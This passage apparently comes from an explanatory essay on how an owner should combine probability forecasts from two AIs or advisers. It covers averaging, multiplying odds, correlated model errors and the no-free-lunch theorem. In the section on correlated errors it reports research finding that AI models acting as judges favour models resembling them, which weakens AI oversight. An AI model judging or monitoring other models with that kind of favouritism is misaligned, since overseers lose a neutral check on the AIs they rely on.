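3. Given only the second expert's number, she matches it.
4. Given both numbers, her credence is a weighted average of them, with fixed weights above zero.

Suppose each of two AIs will state either 90 or 50 percent, and the owner plans to give them equal weight. She hears 90 from the first. If the second also states 90, she will end up at 90, and if it states 50, she will end up at 70. Her credence now has to be an average of 90 and 70, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That average is below 90 unless she is certain that the second AI will agree with the first, so without that certainty she can't match the first AI.

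If the AIs might state many different numbers, the argument starts with the highest. When one AI states it, the other can't go higher, so any disagreement would pull the average down. The other AI must therefore be certain to state the highest number too. The same argument then applies to each lower number in turn, which rules out any disagreement.

Gallow's own proof also covers infinitely many possible numbers. Call the experts' numbers A and B. He first shows that conditions 2 to 4 make each number an unbiased prediction of the other, so that if A is 0.9, the expected value of B is 0.9 as well. It follows that the expected value of A × B equals that of A² and also that of B². Therefore:

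expected value of (A − B)² = expected value of A² − 2 × expected value of AB + expected value of B² = 0

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if A and B are certain to be equal.

A more sophisticated average doesn't solve the problem. The argument from the highest number assumes only that the combined credence lies strictly between two numbers that differ, and Wroński and Gyenis prove that no rule of this kind works when the experts have finitely many numbers to choose from. The size of the mismatch varies, however. In one of their examples, the experts disagree 4 percent of the time, and a person who averages can match one of them exactly and the other to within 0.2 percentage points. In another, one expert always states 20 or 80 percent and the other always states 40 or 60. A person who averages and matches the second expert ends up at 33 percent when she hears only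 that the first has stated 20.

Gallow suggests two solutions. The first is not to adopt either expert's probability on its own. Suppose two AIs each state a probability of 1/3 or 2/3, and neither's answer is evidence about the other's. An owner who averages their answers should move only to 5/12 when she hears 1/3 from one of them, since the other may well state 2/3. The second solution is to rank the experts and use the lower-ranked one only as evidence of what the higher-ranked one thinks.

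You can also keep matching both and give up averaging. A blog post with the same title as Wroński and Gyenis's paper, *How to serve two epistemic masters* (2019), recommends this for objective chance and your own future credence. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 percent. You should side with your later self if she will be certain of rain because she has seen it, but with the chance if she will still be at 60 percent because she hasn't looked outside. No single formula covers both cases. Similarly, the owner with the air and rail shipments should move to 50 percent on hearing 80 and 80, and to 100 on hearing 80 and 100.

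### Averaging or multiplying?

The correct way to combine two reports is to condition on both. But that requires a credence for every combination of reports the owner might hear. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out how quickly the number of combinations grows. With two advisers who give probabilities in tenths about just two claims, there are over 300,000 possibilities. As a shortcut, Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds.

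Suppose half of 1,000 shipments arrive on time. Each of two AIs states 80 percent for 400 of the 500 that arrive and for 100 of the 500 that are late, and 20 percent for the rest. Both are calibrated. If their mistakes are independent, the owner should expect:

| | On time | Late | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both state 80% | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| They disagree | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Both state 20% | 20 | 320 | 6% |

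Two reports of 80 percent are each odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the AIs had instead read the same record in the same way, they would both report 80 percent for the same 500 shipments, of which 400 arrive, so the owner should stay at 80 percent.

Averaging gives 80, 50 and 20 percent for the three rows, so it is right only when the AIs disagree. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that the many symmetrical disagreements like this one in the philosophical literature have made averaging look better than it is. The result of averaging also depends on the order of the reports. Someone at 30 percent who averages with an adviser at 50 and then with one at 80 ends at 60 percent, but if she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 52.5. If she multiplies odds instead, she reaches 63 percent in either order.

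Multiplying the two odds is right only if the owner would be at 50 percent without the AIs. In general, she has to divide by the odds that both AIs started from:

combined odds = first AI's odds × second AI's odds / starting odds

If 80 percent of all shipments arrive, two reports of 80 percent add no information, and the formula gives odds of 4 × 4 / 4, which is again a probability of 80 percent. If 90 percent arrive, each report of 80 percent is evidence against arrival, so the combined odds are 4 × 4 / 9, a probability of 64 percent, which is lower than either report.

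Wroński and Gyenis show that multiplying from even odds can also make it impossible to match an expert. Suppose one AI states only 70 or 80 percent and the other only 60 or 90. When the first states 80, multiplying gives more than 80 whatever the second states. But an owner who matches the first AI must already be between 70 and 80 percent before she hears from either AI, so even odds were the wrong starting point.

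Two advisers can have the same evidence and still make independent mistakes. In an example from David Christensen, a doctor who has worked out a drug dosage is 97 percent confident of it, allowing for slips in her arithmetic. A colleague who did the calculation separately is 96 percent confident of the same dosage. The colleague's lower figure should still make the first doctor more confident, because two people are unlikely to make the same slip. Multiplying their odds gives over 99.8 percent.

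Multiplying two people's odds for an outcome can give the wrong answer when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and two people have separate evidence about which kind it is. Both are 60 percent confident of heads. Multiplying their odds for heads would take them to 69 percent, which is higher than the chance of heads for either kind of coin. Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying their odds that the coin is biased instead, which takes their credence in heads to about 62 percent.

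### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If ten AIs started from even odds and each independently reached a probability of 80 percent for the same claim about a shipment, the combined odds would be over a million to one. Asking one model the same question ten times does not justify that confidence, and using models from different companies may help less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas picking at random among three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had neither in common. *Great Models Think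 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them, so a third AI may not be a neutral judge between two that disagree. Newer models have since replaced those studied, but the trend gives no reason to expect the new ones to be more independent.

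To combine two forecasts, the owner needs to know how often both AIs are wrong about the same shipment. In the table, each AI leans the wrong way on 20 percent of shipments, and both do so on 4 percent. Suppose her records instead show both wrong on 12 percent. Then both are right on 72 percent, and when they agree, they are right about 86 percent of the time (72 / (72 + 12)). The second AI is still worth consulting, but the two together provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

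If she has no such records, and thinks it equally likely that the AIs share all their mistakes or make them independently, her credence should also be 86 percent. This is slightly less than halfway between 80 and 94 because AIs that share their mistakes agree more often, so the agreement is some evidence that these two share theirs.

### No free lunch

Almost no rule for turning advisers' probabilities into a single yes-or-no prediction is safe to use without knowing any of this. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that even when all the advisers are calibrated, any rule that doesn't always follow the same adviser will, apart from a narrow exception, be right less often than the least accurate adviser in some situations.

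Their proof contains a recipe for building such situations. Here is one with 24 shipments:

| Shipments | Outcome | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Late | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Late | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | On time | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | On time | 100% | 40% |
| 7 | On time | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | On time | 70% | 100% |

Both AIs are calibrated. For example, the first gives five shipments a 40 percent chance of arriving on time, and two of them do. If the owner follows either AI alone and predicts whichever outcome it gives the higher probability, she makes five mistakes. If she averages their probabilities, every average is above 50 percent, since even 40 and 70 average to 55. She therefore predicts that every shipment will be on time and makes six mistakes. She also makes six if she multiplies the odds or sides with the more confident AI.

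A rule that predicts "late" when the probabilities are 40% and 70% would get this table right, but the theorem guarantees that the rule fails on some other table. The owner can't tell from the probabilities alone which table describes her situation.

The exception is an adviser who is completely certain. A calibrated AI that states 100 percent is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. So the owner can follow the first AI except when the second states 0 or 100 percent, and in this table she would make only three mistakes. Peng and colleagues suggest dividing work between a person and an AI in this way, with one making the decisions and the other overruling only obvious errors. A probability of 95 percent isn't enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the other adviser disagrees.

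The theorem applies only to whether predictions are right or wrong. Under squared error, averaging two advisers' probabilities never does worse than following the worse adviser. In the table, each AI has a Brier score of about 0.14, while the average of their probabilities has a score of 0.10, so averaging improves the owner's credences even though it worsens her yes-or-no predictions. The theorem also excludes rules that use chance. If she tossed a coin to decide which AI to follow, her expected accuracy would be the average of the two AIs' accuracies, which is no higher than that of the better one.

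To be sure of gaining from a second adviser, the owner needs to know something about the two together, such as that their mistakes are independent, or what happened when they gave each pair of numbers. With a record of this table, she would learn that the outcome is always "late" when the advisers give 40 and 70, and she would make no mistakes. Without such knowledge, even a better AI may not help. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and co-authors in which improving the AI made the human-AI team perform worse.

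### Why a ranking of advisers isn't enough

A counterexample from the discussion of Demski's work on endorsement shows that there may be no ranking of advisers that would let the owner always follow the best one available.

Suppose half of all shipments arrive on time. An AI predicts "on time" or "late" and is wrong 1 percent of the time. A broker makes the same kind of prediction and is wrong 25 percent of the time, independently of the AI. A monitoring program shows a red light when the AI is wrong and a green light otherwise, but makes no prediction about the shipment.

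If the owner has the AI and the broker, she should always follow the AI. Out of 10,000 shipments, they will disagree about 2,550, and the AI will be right about 2,475 of those. If she has the broker and the monitor, she should always follow the broker, because the monitor's light is no help when she hasn't seen the AI's answer. So she prefers the AI to the broker and the broker to the monitor. But if she has the AI and the monitor, she shouldn't always follow the AI, because when the light is red, she should believe the opposite of what the AI predicts.

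The monitor is useless for predicting shipments on its own, but combined with the AI it is more useful than the broker, because it makes her predictions perfect. An adviser's value therefore depends on which other advisers she is listening to, so scoring each adviser's accuracy separately can't measure it.

### What to find out before combining advisers

The owner should first ask what evidence each adviser has seen. If one has all the other's evidence and more, and she would adopt its probability if she heard from it alone, she can ignore the other. If they started from the same evidence and then each found something new, she can multiply their odds and divide by the odds that the shared evidence supports. She also needs to know whether they could have misread the shared evidence in the same way, and the best guide is a record of cases where both were wrong.

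She also needs to know whether either adviser has already taken the other into account. Suppose two independent AIs would each state 80 percent, but they exchange answers first and both correctly move to 94 percent, or odds of about 16 to 1. If the owner treats these as independent reports, she multiplies 16 by 16 and becomes 99.6 percent confident, because she counts the same evidence twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by halving each report's weight, which means taking the square root of its odds, and this brings her back to 94 percent.

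Sometimes only one expert sees the other's estimate. If a broker reads the AI's 80 percent, weighs it properly against what he knows and also arrives at 80, the owner should be at 80 percent, because his estimate already takes the AI's into account. The same is true if he simply repeats the AI's number. She should move to 94 percent only if he reached 80 percent independently, so she should ask for his estimate before he sees the AI's.
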